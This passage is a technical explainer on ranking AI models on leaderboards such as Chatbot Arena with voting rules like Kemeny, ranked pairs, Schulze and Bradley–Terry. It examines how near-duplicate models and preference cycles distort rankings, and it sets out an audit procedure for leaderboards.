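Adding two copies of C makes Kemeny's rule fail too. Keeping A first now means overruling three majorities with a margin of 10 each, one for C and one for each copy, while putting A last means overruling only A's win over B, which has a margin of 20. The ranking changes from A, B, C to B, C, the two copies, A. Ranked pairs and Schulze still put A first because they compare individual majorities instead of adding them up.

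The next table shows which requirements each rule meets in general. The Borda column represents Bradley–Terry with equal numbers of votes. Population consistency means that if two separate groups of voters each choose the same winner, the combined group does too.

| Requirement | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny | Ranked pairs | Schulze | Maximal lottery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet criterion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* |
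| Independence of clones | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lanctot and colleagues (2023) |
| Population consistency | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Lanctot and colleagues (2023) |
| Participation | Yes | No | No | No | No | Theorem does not apply | Moulin's 1988 theorem for the four "No" entries; the previous section for Borda |

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, notes that Tideman's original version of ranked pairs failed the clone requirement, and that Thomas Zavist and Tideman published a version in 1989 that meets it. This version and Schulze both meet the requirement for exact clones, but Delemazure finds that with four or more candidates, neither ranked pairs nor Schulze does so in general for candidates that are only close to being clones.

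If a ranking method fails population consistency, a model could lead among English prompts and among all other prompts, yet not lead overall. This requires a cycle or a tie in at least one of the groups, because a model that beats every rival in both groups also beats every rival in the combined votes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kemeny's rule as the only rule that is consistent, meets the Condorcet criterion and treats all candidates alike. This does not contradict the table, because it refers to consistency of whole rankings. Under Kemeny's rule, two groups that produce the same complete order also produce it when combined, but if they agree only on the winner, a different model can win the combined vote.

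Moulin's theorem concerns complete rankings of at least four candidates. When each vote is a single battle, an honest vote can hurt the voter even with only three candidates. In the cycle above, A wins because C's victory over A is the narrowest of the three. Suppose C's victory were almost as large as A's victory over B, and a user who ranks the models C, A, B is shown C and A. An honest vote for C could make A's victory over B the narrowest. Ranked pairs would then skip that victory and return B, C, A, so the user's least favourite model would win. Bradley–Terry has a similar flaw, so this isn't a reason to prefer it on a site that collects battles.

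None of the four ranking rules meets independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Arrow's theorem implies. If C had beaten A by 65 to 35, ranked pairs would have fixed that result before A's win over B and put B first, even with every vote between A and B unchanged. Under these rules such a reversal requires a cycle, whereas Bradley–Terry can reverse two models even when all the majorities fit one order, as the 55/45 example showed. Lanctot and colleagues say that maximal lotteries meet a version of this requirement designed for lotteries. Even so, removing C from the cycle raises A's probability from 4/7 to 1.

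### Tests on AI evaluation data

In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using voting rules to evaluate AI systems in general. Their method treats each task as a voter that ranks the systems by how well they did on it, so scores from a driving game and a shooting game don't need a common scale. The paper compared nine voting rules, including the five above, with Elo and with Nash averaging, an earlier game-theoretic method that ranks systems against an adversarial choice of tasks.

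On 54 Atari games and eight game-playing programs, all nine voting rules ranked Rainbow first, and it was also the Condorcet winner. Only one program, A3C, changed position relative to the others when the rule changed. Nash averaging put all its weight on four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie. Adding human players and a program that moved at random led it to a different four-way tie, with weight on only one of the original four games. The same addition barely changed how the voting rules ordered the original eight programs.

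The rankings had more scope to differ on AgentBench, a test of language models on tasks such as web shopping and operating a database, because it had 25 models and only eight tasks to act as voters. GPT-4 came first under every rule. Elo and Borda ranked ChatGLM2 fifth, while Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze and a repeated version of maximal lotteries ranked Claude Instant fifth. With only eight voters, this is better evidence that the rules can differ in practice than that either model deserved fifth place.

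The test closest to a public leaderboard used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with votes on 20 models. The Condorcet rules mostly agreed with the site's Elo ranking, and they all put GPT-4 first and Claude v1 second. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also found that GPT-4 beat every other model selected from this dataset, although the full set of majority results did not fit a single ranking. When one model beats all the others, every Condorcet rule ranks it first, so the rules can differ only on the lower places.

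Lanctot and colleagues tested how well rankings predict results using 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, between 52,958 people. They ranked the players using 28,049 games and counted how many pairs of players finished the other 3,000 in the opposite order to the ranking, repeating this for 50 random splits. Copeland's rule made significantly fewer errors than Elo, and Borda made significantly more. In the 2024 study, Copeland and Elo both averaged 8.34 errors among the 21 pairs in a game. Random guessing would give 10.5, so neither ranking predicted much. That study fitted Elo with a batch method and tested only on players who had appeared in the training games, and either choice might explain why Copeland's advantage disappeared.

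Two studies compare a wider range of rules, but against a reference ranking that favours certain answers. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models. Every model answered 30 questions from each of four mathematics competitions, 80 times per question. For each competition, between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order as average accuracy. On average, a method disagreed with that order on about 3% of pairs of models. Some voting rules were among the furthest away, notably variants of minimax, which ranks a candidate by its worst defeat, and of Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with low Borda scores. Because the reference was an average, the study measures how close each rule comes to averaging and doesn't show that the outliers were wrong. Still, most methods gave similar rankings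 when every model answered every question many times.

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) had language models assess one another's answers, combined the assessments with nine rules and compared the resulting rankings with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Kemeny's rule had the highest median correlation with the leaderboard. This is some evidence that it combines many noisy judgements well, but the leaderboard itself ranks models by fitted scores, so the comparison can't show that Kemeny's rule improves on such scores.

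### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Kemeny's rule is attractive if the aim is to contradict as few votes as possible, but the number of possible orders grows too fast to check them all. Sixteen candidates can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and for Arena's 427 models the number of orders has more than 900 digits. Lanctot and colleagues (2024) approximate the rule with Soft Condorcet Optimization, which gives each model a rating and adjusts the ratings to reduce the number of contradicted votes.

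A vote for $a$ over $b$ counts as a mistake under Kemeny's rule if $b$ ranks higher. This is a yes-or-no quantity, so a small change in a rating usually has no effect and gives an algorithm nothing to follow. The soft version replaces it with a smooth curve:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{a,b} N(a,b)\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_b - \theta_a}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $N(a,b)$ is the number of votes for $a$ over $b$, $\theta$ is a rating, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Bradley–Terry. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the curve rises. When $\tau$ is small, each vote adds almost 0 to the loss if the model it favors has the higher rating, and almost 1 if that model has the lower rating.

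Bradley–Terry instead adds up $-\ln \sigma(\theta_a - \theta_b)$. With $\tau = 1$, a vote for a model rated five units below its rival adds 0.99 to the soft Condorcet loss and 5.01 to the Bradley–Terry loss. At ten units, it adds about 1 and 10. Bradley–Terry therefore gives up some accuracy on close pairs to avoid large errors on lopsided ones, while the soft Condorcet loss mainly counts the votes that the ranking gets wrong.

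Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner always has the highest rating allowed when the loss is at its minimum. In their example, two voters rank the models A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, but A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six. Elo ranks A first, while the new method ranks C first.

The lowest loss is hard to find because the curve creates valleys in which an algorithm can get stuck. The only method with a guarantee that the researchers tried was slow and numerically unstable with five or more candidates. Ordinary gradient descent did well on real rankings from PrefLib, an archive of election, sports and other ranking data. For 865 sets of votes with at most ten candidates, the researchers could compute Kemeny's exact answer, and the average share of pairs in the wrong order ranged from 0% to 4.3%, depending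 on the number of candidates. Where a Condorcet winner existed, the method put it first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 candidates, but in only 56% of cases with more than 500.

On the Diplomacy games, Soft Condorcet Optimization made 8.10 errors per game, compared with 8.34 for Elo and Copeland. A variant with a different loss made 8.05. The figures for Soft Condorcet Optimization and its variant are the lowest reached during training. Errors rose again afterwards, so a user would need a way to tell when to stop. The variant's loss has no local minima above the global minimum, but the variant lacks the main guarantee and, like Elo, puts A first in the five-voter example.

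*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* used the method in 2026 to rank 16 candidates, counting each of 19 or 360 games as a voter. The method's weak point for a public leaderboard is cloned models. Because it approximates Kemeny's rule, it should show the same reversal as in the cycle above, where two copies of C moved A from first to last.

### Missing pairs and narrow majorities

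The majority rules need head-to-head results, many of which are missing on a leaderboard. Suppose an old model X beat a middling model M by 60 to 40 and then retired. A new model N beats M by 80 to 20 but never met X. Bradley–Terry puts N 170 points ahead of X. All five majority rules rank the two equally, since each has beaten M and lost to no other model. A model that beat all its rivals in 2023 and then retired could remain undefeated indefinitely.

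Lanctot and colleagues tested missing data by simulating tournaments among 20 players with known skill. Players met at random in one version and tended to meet opponents of similar skill in the other, which is closer to how Arena steers battles towards uncertain pairs. When at least 59% of pairs had never met, Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true order in both versions. Elo did about as well when players met at random but worse when they met similar opponents. Maximal lotteries were among the least accurate methods, especially with similar opponents, where ranked pairs was about as accurate as Soft Condorcet Optimization. At least some majority rules can therefore cope with missing pairs, but a leaderboard with many of them has good reason to avoid plain maximal lotteries.

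Majority results are also unreliable for pairs with few votes. If one model's true win rate against another is 51%, which is about a seven-point lead on Arena, a majority of 100 votes favors the better model only about 58% of the time. Getting the right result 95% of the time would take about 6,800 votes on that pair alone. Copeland's rule is the most affected because it awards a full point for each of these nearly random results.

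Using the margins can make a ranking more stable. In the worked cycle, C's win over A is the least certain result. If a new sample of votes reversed it, Copeland's three-way tie would become A, B, C. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny would still return A, B, C, because they had already overruled C's win as the smallest of the three. Maximal lotteries also use margins, but their probabilities can still change sharply. If C led A by only a vote or two in a very large sample, the lottery would give A about two thirds and C about one third. If A pulled ahead by one vote, C's share would fall to zero.

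In the Chatbot Arena data, for example, the repeated lottery that Lanctot and colleagues used in 2023 put three weaker models, GPT4All, RWKV and ChatGLM, on the same level because they formed a cycle. GPT4All beat RWKV by two votes, RWKV beat ChatGLM by 20, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All by two. The two-vote margins could easily be chance. Yet ChatGLM's win over GPT4All lifted it above Alpaca and an OpenAssistant model, which had beaten it by 33 and 28 votes. Copeland's rule put ChatGLM below both.

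Margins can be measured in votes or in percentage points. Lanctot and colleagues count votes, while Khalaf and colleagues divide by the number of battles and set the margin to zero for pairs that never met. The choice changes the maximal lottery for the cycle of three models in the 2024 Arena table, where the widest win rested on the fewest votes. With percentage points, the lottery gives GPT-3.5 Turbo a probability of about 62% and Claude 2.1 about 31%. With votes, it gives Claude 2.1 about 70% and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 19%. Ranked pairs returns the order Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo either way, though the choice can change its ranking in other cases. Percentages can let a handful of votes outweigh thousands, but vote margins depend partly on how often the site pairs the models.

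### Computing time and lotteries

Computing time is a serious problem only for Kemeny's rule. According to Lanctot and colleagues, computing time grows with the square of the number of models for Copeland, and with the cube for ranked pairs and Schulze. For 427 models, the cube is about 78 million, which is trivial for a modern computer. Solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, also gives the maximal lottery in reasonable time. The 52,958 Diplomacy players were too many for ranked pairs and maximal lotteries, but no AI leaderboard is near that size.

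Even Kemeny's rule is often feasible to compute on real votes. If every model in one group beats every model in another, Kemeny's order always puts the first group on top, so a computer can order each group separately. The published Copeland scores show that the 20 Arena models split into such groups, the largest with six models. That leaves at most 720 orders to check for any group, compared with about 2.4 quintillion for all 20 models at once. A leaderboard with many near-equal models would have larger groups, and an approximation may then be the only option.

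A more basic drawback of maximal lotteries for a leaderboard is that they don't produce a ranking. When there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, however good the other models are. Khalaf and colleagues found this on public Arena votes, where the lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When there is no Condorcet winner, the probabilities still don't measure quality. In the worked cycle, 70% of voters prefer B to C, but C gets twice B's probability because C is the only model that beats A.

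Lanctot and colleagues rank models by running the lottery repeatedly. They put every model with a positive probability on the top level, then run the lottery again on the rest to fill the next level, and so on. Within a level, they rank models by probability. This worked well for the top six models on AgentBench, each of which was alone on its level. In the worked cycle, the method gives the ranking A, C, B, which puts the model with 30% support above the one with 70%. It would be better to publish the levels and leave models on the same level unranked.

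Khalaf and colleagues instead use the lottery to find a small set of leading models. To make the set less sensitive to who happens to vote, they choose the lottery with the best worst-case result across plausible mixes of users. With Arena votes grouped by language, the set grew from one model to four, and the difference between win rates on the votes used to choose the lottery and on new votes shrank from about 6% to 2%. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the game by adding a player who chooses the prompts. A shortlist of leading models is useful to a company that can send different requests to different models, but ranked pairs or Schulze is better for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is eighth or twelfth.

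## Testing whether near-duplicate models change the ranking

Developers often have several versions of one model on a leaderboard at once, such as dated releases, different sizes and successive generations. The number of versions one company enters should not change how other companies' models rank against each other. With Bradley–Terry, adding versions of one model can change the order of the others, even with unlimited votes.

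The requirement comes from *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987), which opens with an election for class treasurer. Tideman, then twelve, was running against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

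Tideman's axiom limits how removing a clone from the ballot can change the winner. A candidate outside the group of clones must win after the removal if and only if it would have won before. A member of the group must win after the removal if and only if some member would have won before.

In the class election, the copy hurt its original by splitting its votes. This cannot happen in a battle, because the voter compares only two answers. Tideman points out that under the Borda count, a candidate instead gains on its rivals if every voter ranks a copy immediately below it. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) therefore calls plurality "clone-negative" and Borda "clone-positive". Bradley–Terry gives the same order as Borda when every pair has the same number of votes, so adding a copy can help a model in the same way.

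### A weaker copy of one's own model

In the earlier example with 55 and 45 voters, B overtook A when C joined, a clone that every voter placed just below B. The size of the effect depends on how much worse the copy is. Suppose a share $q$ of voters prefer A to B, every voter ranks the copy next to B, and B wins a share $r$ of its battles against the copy. The total win rates are then

$$\text{A: } 2q, \qquad \text{B: } (1-q) + r$$

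so B ranks above A whenever $q$ is less than $(1+r)/3$. If every voter prefers B to its copy, $r$ is 1, and A needs more than two thirds of the voters to stay ahead. With ten such copies, A would need almost 92%. If B wins only 55% of its battles against a single copy, A needs just under 52%. An exact copy, which wins half its battles against B, leaves the order of A and B unchanged here.

The trick relies on divided voters. A's supporters rank A above both versions of B, and B's supporters rank both versions above A, so A wins equally often against the stronger version and the weaker one. If the votes fitted Bradley–Terry, A would beat the weaker version more often, and those extra wins would keep A ahead.

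### Copies of someone else's model

A developer can also gain from exact copies of a third model. Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, A beats D in 60%, and B beats D in 75%. Every pair has the same number of votes, and D wins half its battles against its copy.

| Models on the leaderboard | A's total win rate | B's total win rate | Bradley–Terry result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A leads by 70 points |
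| A, B, D | 1.20 | 1.15 | A leads by 12 points |
| A, B, D, copy of D | 1.80 | 1.90 | B leads by 19 points |

Each copy of D adds 0.60 to A's total and 0.75 to B's, so B gains 0.15 on A. A was only 0.05 ahead, so one copy is enough to put B ahead. As more copies are added, B's lead approaches 120 points, the gap that battles against D alone would give. If D's weights are public, B's developer could move B past A without changing B, by submitting a lightly altered version of D.

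A beats both B and D, and B beats D, so there is no majority cycle. But the win rates don't fit a single score per model. A's odds against B are 3 to 2 and B's odds against D are 3 to 1, so under Bradley–Terry, A should beat D with odds of 9 to 2, or 82% of the time. When the win rates do fit, the model with the higher score also has a higher win rate against every third model, and copies cannot reverse the order.

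Both examples assume unlimited votes. When votes are limited, extra copies also give a developer more chances of a lucky score, as Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. The section on developers who submit many versions discusses this.

### What the majority rules do with copies

All five majority rules from the previous section put A first in the table above, no matter how many copies of D are added, because A still beats every other model head to head. When no model beats all the others, adding exact clones can change the result under Copeland and Kemeny, as the earlier cycle showed, but not under ranked pairs, Schulze or maximal lotteries.

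Exact copies have the same true margin against every rival, so ranked pairs must decide which of two equal margins to fix first. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) adds a tie-breaking rule for this reason. Maximal lotteries have a similar problem when several lotteries are optimal. Suppose A and B tie. Spreading the probability as evenly as possible gives each one half, but if an exact copy of B joins, it gives B and its copy two thirds between them. For their game-theoretic ratings, Liu and colleagues replace the usual measure of evenness with one that treats identical options as one.

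A test that adds only one copy of a model can also miss a failure. Tideman found that a pair of clones doesn't change the result under minimax or Young's rule, but a group of three or more can.

### Adding copies to Arena votes

Fleisig and colleagues call this tactic strategic nomination and tried it on more than 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. For each target model, they searched for the other model whose copies would help the target most. They then added up to ten copies of that model, each with a duplicate of its battles, and refitted the scores. Targets usually gained one to seven places, and the largest gain was 15, from 19th to 4th. Models with many rivals just above them were the easiest to move up.

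These figures come from a strong attack. Each target was helped by copies of whichever of 54 candidates raised it most, and ten copies would make up 15% of the enlarged leaderboard. The average model in the data had at least 3,600 battles, so ten copies would add 36,000 or more to a set of about 100,000. Duplicating battles also repeats any luck in them. If D happened to do well against A in a few dozen battles, ten copies would repeat that result ten times, whereas a real copy would collect new votes.

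The number of places gained also depends on the size of the leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues varied the number of votes from a quarter to twice the original and found the attack slightly easier with more votes, but they kept the same 55 models. On Arena's current text leaderboard, with 427 models, ten copies would be only about 2% of the models. Matching the experiment's share would take almost 80 copies, which the site's staff would surely notice.

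### Removing models that are already there

Real leaderboards contain families of related models, so researchers can also test for the effect by removing models. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family at a time, refitted the scores and compared the remaining models' order with that in the full data. The presence of a family could move another model by up to four places in either direction. Claude models had the widest effect, probably because the strongest of them had about 14,000 battles, compared with 10,000 for the next most active model. Some models gained from their own relatives, including Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of Google's Gemma 2, which each ranked two places higher with their families present.

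Removing a family also removes many votes, which alone would move some models. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of votes at random. This explained some of the movement, but the boosts from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families were larger than any that random removal produced. When they removed single models instead of families, 38% of models moved further than in any of five random trials. This is fairly good evidence that the mix of opponents affects the ranking on a real leaderboard, although five trials are too few to show how far chance alone could move a model.

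*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* reports larger shifts in an older Arena dataset with 64 models and about 57,000 votes. Removing the most influential model, along with 6.2% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 others, one by ten places, and changed five of the top ten places. This dataset has about half as many votes per model as the one Fleisig and colleagues used, so its ranks are less certain to begin with.

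How much the ranking changes when a model is removed depends on more than the number of votes lost. In MT-Bench, a smaller set of human comparisons, dropping the most influential model removed 30% of the votes but changed no ranks. Across the seven datasets in the study, a model's influence depended most consistently on how well connected it was to the others through battles.

### Harmonic reweighting

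The simplest defence is to stop developers from entering many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also propose a change to the scoring, based on the Dowdall method, or harmonic Borda, a variant of the Borda count that Nauru uses in elections. Standard Borda adds the same number of points for each step up a voter's ranking. Dowdall gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, so extra candidates near the bottom of a ballot make little difference.

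A leaderboard has no full ballots, so the researchers first rank the models by how many rivals each one beats head to head. A win by the model in place $r$ then gets the weight

$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

and they fit Bradley–Terry to the weighted wins. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives the ordinary method. They measured how far strategic nomination could still move each model:

| $\beta$ | Largest gain (places) | Average best gain (places) | Pairs of models that change order, out of 1,485 |
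|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | none |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | about 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | about 40 |
| 1.00 | 12 | 4.39 | about 110 |

The last column is calculated from the rank correlations that Fleisig and colleagues report between each new ranking and the ordinary one. They prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average. A setting of 0.50 seems at least as good, because it lowers both the largest and the average gain and reverses about half as many pairs.

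The reweighting distorts the win rates predicted from the scores. Suppose the top two models split 100 battles evenly. With $\beta$ at 0.75, the leader's 50 wins count in full, but the other model's 50 wins count as about 31. From those battles alone, the formula would put the leader 82 points ahead and predict that it wins 62% of the time. The weights also depend on how many rivals each model beats, which is Copeland's rule and is itself sensitive to clones. The reweighting therefore limits the effect of clones on the ranking but does not eliminate it.

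### Votes between related models

Bradley–Terry is least accurate for the comparisons that interest a developer most, between a new version of a model and the old one. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They labelled pairs of models as versions of one model, sizes of one generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier $k$ to the usual formula:

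$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Unrelated pairs have a multiplier of 1. A higher value means that voters favour the better model more often than the scores predict, which the researchers call decisiveness. Leaving out ties, they estimated these multipliers:

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
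| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%. For example, the larger Llama 3 model won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller one, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against shared opponents.

The likely explanation is that near-duplicates share most of their strengths and weaknesses. When a voter compares them, the shared features cancel out and the choice rests on the few details that differ. In a standard model of noisy choice, the multiplier is

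$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the random parts of two related models' appeal and $\rho_0$ is the same correlation for unrelated models. If $\rho_0$ is zero, a multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of about 0.47.

The estimate for versions depends on how the analysis treats ties. Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Counting each tie as half a win, as Chiang and colleagues did, lowers the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 when ties were left out. These multipliers are all above 1 but vary, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

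Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. The correction doesn't affect votes between unrelated models, which made up about 89% of the total. In the Llama example, the larger model's extra 4.4 percentage points against one opponent add about a quarter of a point to its score when averaged over 128 opponents with equal votes.

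This doesn't contradict the gains that Fleisig and colleagues found. Bakshi and colleagues kept the same models and changed only the predicted odds between relatives. Adding ten copies changes how much each opponent counts, which can reorder two models that have no relatives.

Bakshi and colleagues recommend that a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one have the two battle directly. In their simulations, about 260 votes on these direct battles were enough to estimate the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. An estimate from battles against other models stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were used.

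### The red bus and the blue bus

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom, which also underlies Bradley–Terry, that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The axiom can fail when two options are nearly identical. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The two buses would split the bus passengers, leaving half the commuters in cars and a quarter on each bus. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between car and red bus would instead stay at 1 to 1, so if commuters liked the two buses equally, each option would get a third of them. The economist Gérard Debreu first raised this objection in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music.

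Arena never shows voters three answers at once, so its votes can't test this directly. Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges instead. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models made 138,400 judgements, each choosing the best of two or three anonymous answers. The researchers compared two kinds of three-answer menu. Both included answers from a model, S, and an unrelated model, T. The third answer came from a close relative of S in one kind, and from an unrelated model about as strong as that relative in the other.

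The odds of T over S were about 11% higher when S's relative was present, whereas Luce's axiom requires them to be the same in both menus. The relative therefore took a larger share of S's votes than of T's. The log of the odds rose by 0.10, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.16. It would rise by 0.69 if S and its relative were perfect substitutes like the two buses, so the measured effect was about a seventh as large.

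The mix of prompts may explain part of this small effect. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, which can produce the pattern in pooled data even if every choice satisfies the axiom. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the rise was only 0.03, and the interval included zero. They also examined ratings from 1,396 people who had seen up to four answers on one screen, and found a clear shift for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. The menu test is therefore weaker evidence than the Arena votes that the one-score model fails for near-duplicates.

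### When copies are not exact

The guarantees for ranked pairs and Schulze apply only to exact clones, meaning models that no voter separates by ranking another model between them. On a leaderboard with thousands of voters, someone will almost always separate two versions of the same model. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) warns that such guarantees can fail if a copy has any noise.

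Delemazure uses two measures of how close two candidates are to being clones. The first, $\alpha$, is the share of voters who rank some other candidate between them. The second, $\beta$, is the average number of candidates that voters rank between them (unrelated to the $\beta$ in harmonic reweighting). If one voter in ten puts 98 candidates between two models and the others put none, $\alpha$ is only 0.1 but $\beta$ is 9.8.

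A leaderboard's data do not include either number, but its win rates put a lower limit on $\alpha$. A voter who ranks two models next to each other must rank any third model above both or below both. The two models' true win rates against that third model can therefore differ by at most $\alpha$. If two versions have true win rates of 60% and 45% against the same rival, at least 15% of voters do not rank them next to each other.

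Delemazure's strict test requires that removing either near-duplicate doesn't change the result, except that if the removed model had won, the other near-duplicate must now win. No reasonable rule passes. Suppose 500 voters rank the models A, B, C, another 500 rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. A and B are near-duplicates because only one of the 1,001 voters ranks C between them. A beats both of the others by one vote, so a Condorcet rule elects it. If A is removed, the test requires B to win, but C beats B by 501 to 500. Electing B or C instead of A leads to a similar contradiction.

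The strict test arguably asks too much, so Delemazure also defines a weak version, in which at least one of the two near-duplicates can leave without changing the result. With four or more candidates, ranked pairs and Schulze can fail even this, however small $\alpha$ is. In one case with 1,026 voters, only 13 separate the near-duplicates W and X. These are the majority results:

- W beats X by 1,006 votes and Z by 4.
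- X beats Y by 12.
- Y beats W by 8.
- Z beats X by 2, and Y ties with Z.

Ranked pairs and Schulze both elect W. Removing X makes Y win, and removing W makes Z win, so one of W and X wins only when both are included. But every pairwise result except W against X is 50.6% to 49.4% or closer, so on a leaderboard chance would probably be a bigger concern than the near-duplicates.

The weak guarantee still holds in several cases. If there is a Condorcet winner, every Condorcet rule keeps it first when any other candidate leaves, near-duplicate or not. GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner in the Arena votes that Lanctot and colleagues studied. Ranked pairs and Schulze also meet the guarantee when there are only three candidates and the rule gives a single winner. The same is true with more candidates if no pair ties and the top group, meaning the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside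 it, has at most three members. Delemazure notes that elections with many voters usually have either a Condorcet winner or a top group this small. These results apply only to first place and do not protect lower ranks.

Delemazure also tested the rules on real ballots, using pairs of candidates that at most 20% of voters separated. The table gives the share of these pairs that passed the strict test, with the share that passed the weak test in brackets.

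| Votes | Ranked pairs | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups ranking AI-written statements | 83% (96%) | 71% (93%) |
| Scottish local elections | 94% (100%) | 84% (92%) |
| Figure skating judges | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

None of the 1,070 Scottish elections contained exact clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. Ranked pairs still did better than Borda on near-duplicates in those elections. So Tideman's axiom seems to be a useful guide to how a rule treats near-duplicates, although its guarantee covers only exact clones.

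### How to audit a leaderboard

These results suggest a practical audit for anyone who has the votes:

1. *Group the models before looking at the results.* Use public names and model cards to mark versions, sizes and labs, as Bakshi and colleagues did. Similar wording can reveal relationships that a developer has not announced: in their data, versions of one model were at least 2.4 standard deviations above the average pair in similarity of wording.
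2. *Refit the scores without each model, then without each whole family.* Compare only the models that remain, and record changes in score gaps as well as ranks, because a one-point change can move a model several places in a crowded part of the table. If hundreds of refits take too long, the perturbation framework includes a fast approximation that picks out the most influential models to check first.
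3. *Separate the effect from chance.* Draw many random samples of users, keeping each user's votes together. Fit each sample with and without the family, and see how much the change in each gap varies. Removing random battles is a simpler control, but it needs far more than five trials.
4. *Look at the win rates behind each reversal.* If B gains on A when D is present, check whether B beats D more often than A does, and whether enough votes support both figures. With equal votes per pair, A's lead in total win rate divided by B's advantage against D gives the number of copies needed to close the gap.
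5. *Add copies.* Try one, two and ten, including some slightly worse than the original. Simulate new votes from the estimated win rates instead of duplicating old battles.
6. *Rank the same votes with ranked pairs or Schulze.* If A beats B in direct battles and these rules keep A ahead with and without the copies, the reversal comes from Bradley–Terry's scoring and not from the voters.

Removing whole families matters because removing only one member can understate the family's effect on the ranking. In the example with two copies of D, removing one copy changes B's 19-point lead into a 12-point lead for A. Removing both gives A a 70-point lead, which is what the direct votes between A and B support.

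If the audit finds a problem, the leaderboard can publish a second fit that counts each family once. This fit leaves out battles within a family and divides the weight of every other battle by the number of models in each competitor's family. For example, a battle between a model from a family of three and a model with no relatives counts a third as much. Direct votes can then settle the order within the family. With equal votes per pair, this fit gives A its 12-point lead over B however many exact copies of D there are. It also puts A 35 points ahead of B in the example with 55 and 45 voters, where C is B's clone. The method's weakness is that someone has to decide which models belong together. Bakshi and colleagues had to make judgement calls for 13 of their models.

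## Testing whether preferences form cycles

When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any ranking of the three models contradicts at least one majority. A cycle like this can appear in a leaderboard's votes because chance tipped some close results, because voters with consistent rankings disagree with one another, or because an individual voter makes inconsistent choices. Collecting more votes helps remove the cycle only if chance caused it.

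### Where cycles come from

Suppose three models are equally good and every pair has an odd number of votes, which rules out ties. Either model in a pair is equally likely to win the majority, so the three pairs have eight equally likely sets of results. Two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction. Chance alone therefore produces a cycle a quarter of the time, however many votes each pair has.

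If the models differ even slightly, more votes make a cycle less likely. When A leads B by seven points on Arena's scale and B leads C by seven, the chance of a cycle is about 23% with 101 votes per pair, 12% with 1,001 and 0.05% with 10,001.

Disagreement between voters can produce a cycle that collecting more votes won't remove. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even though every voter is consistent. The groups can differ in size, and the cycle still occurs as long as each has less than half the voters.

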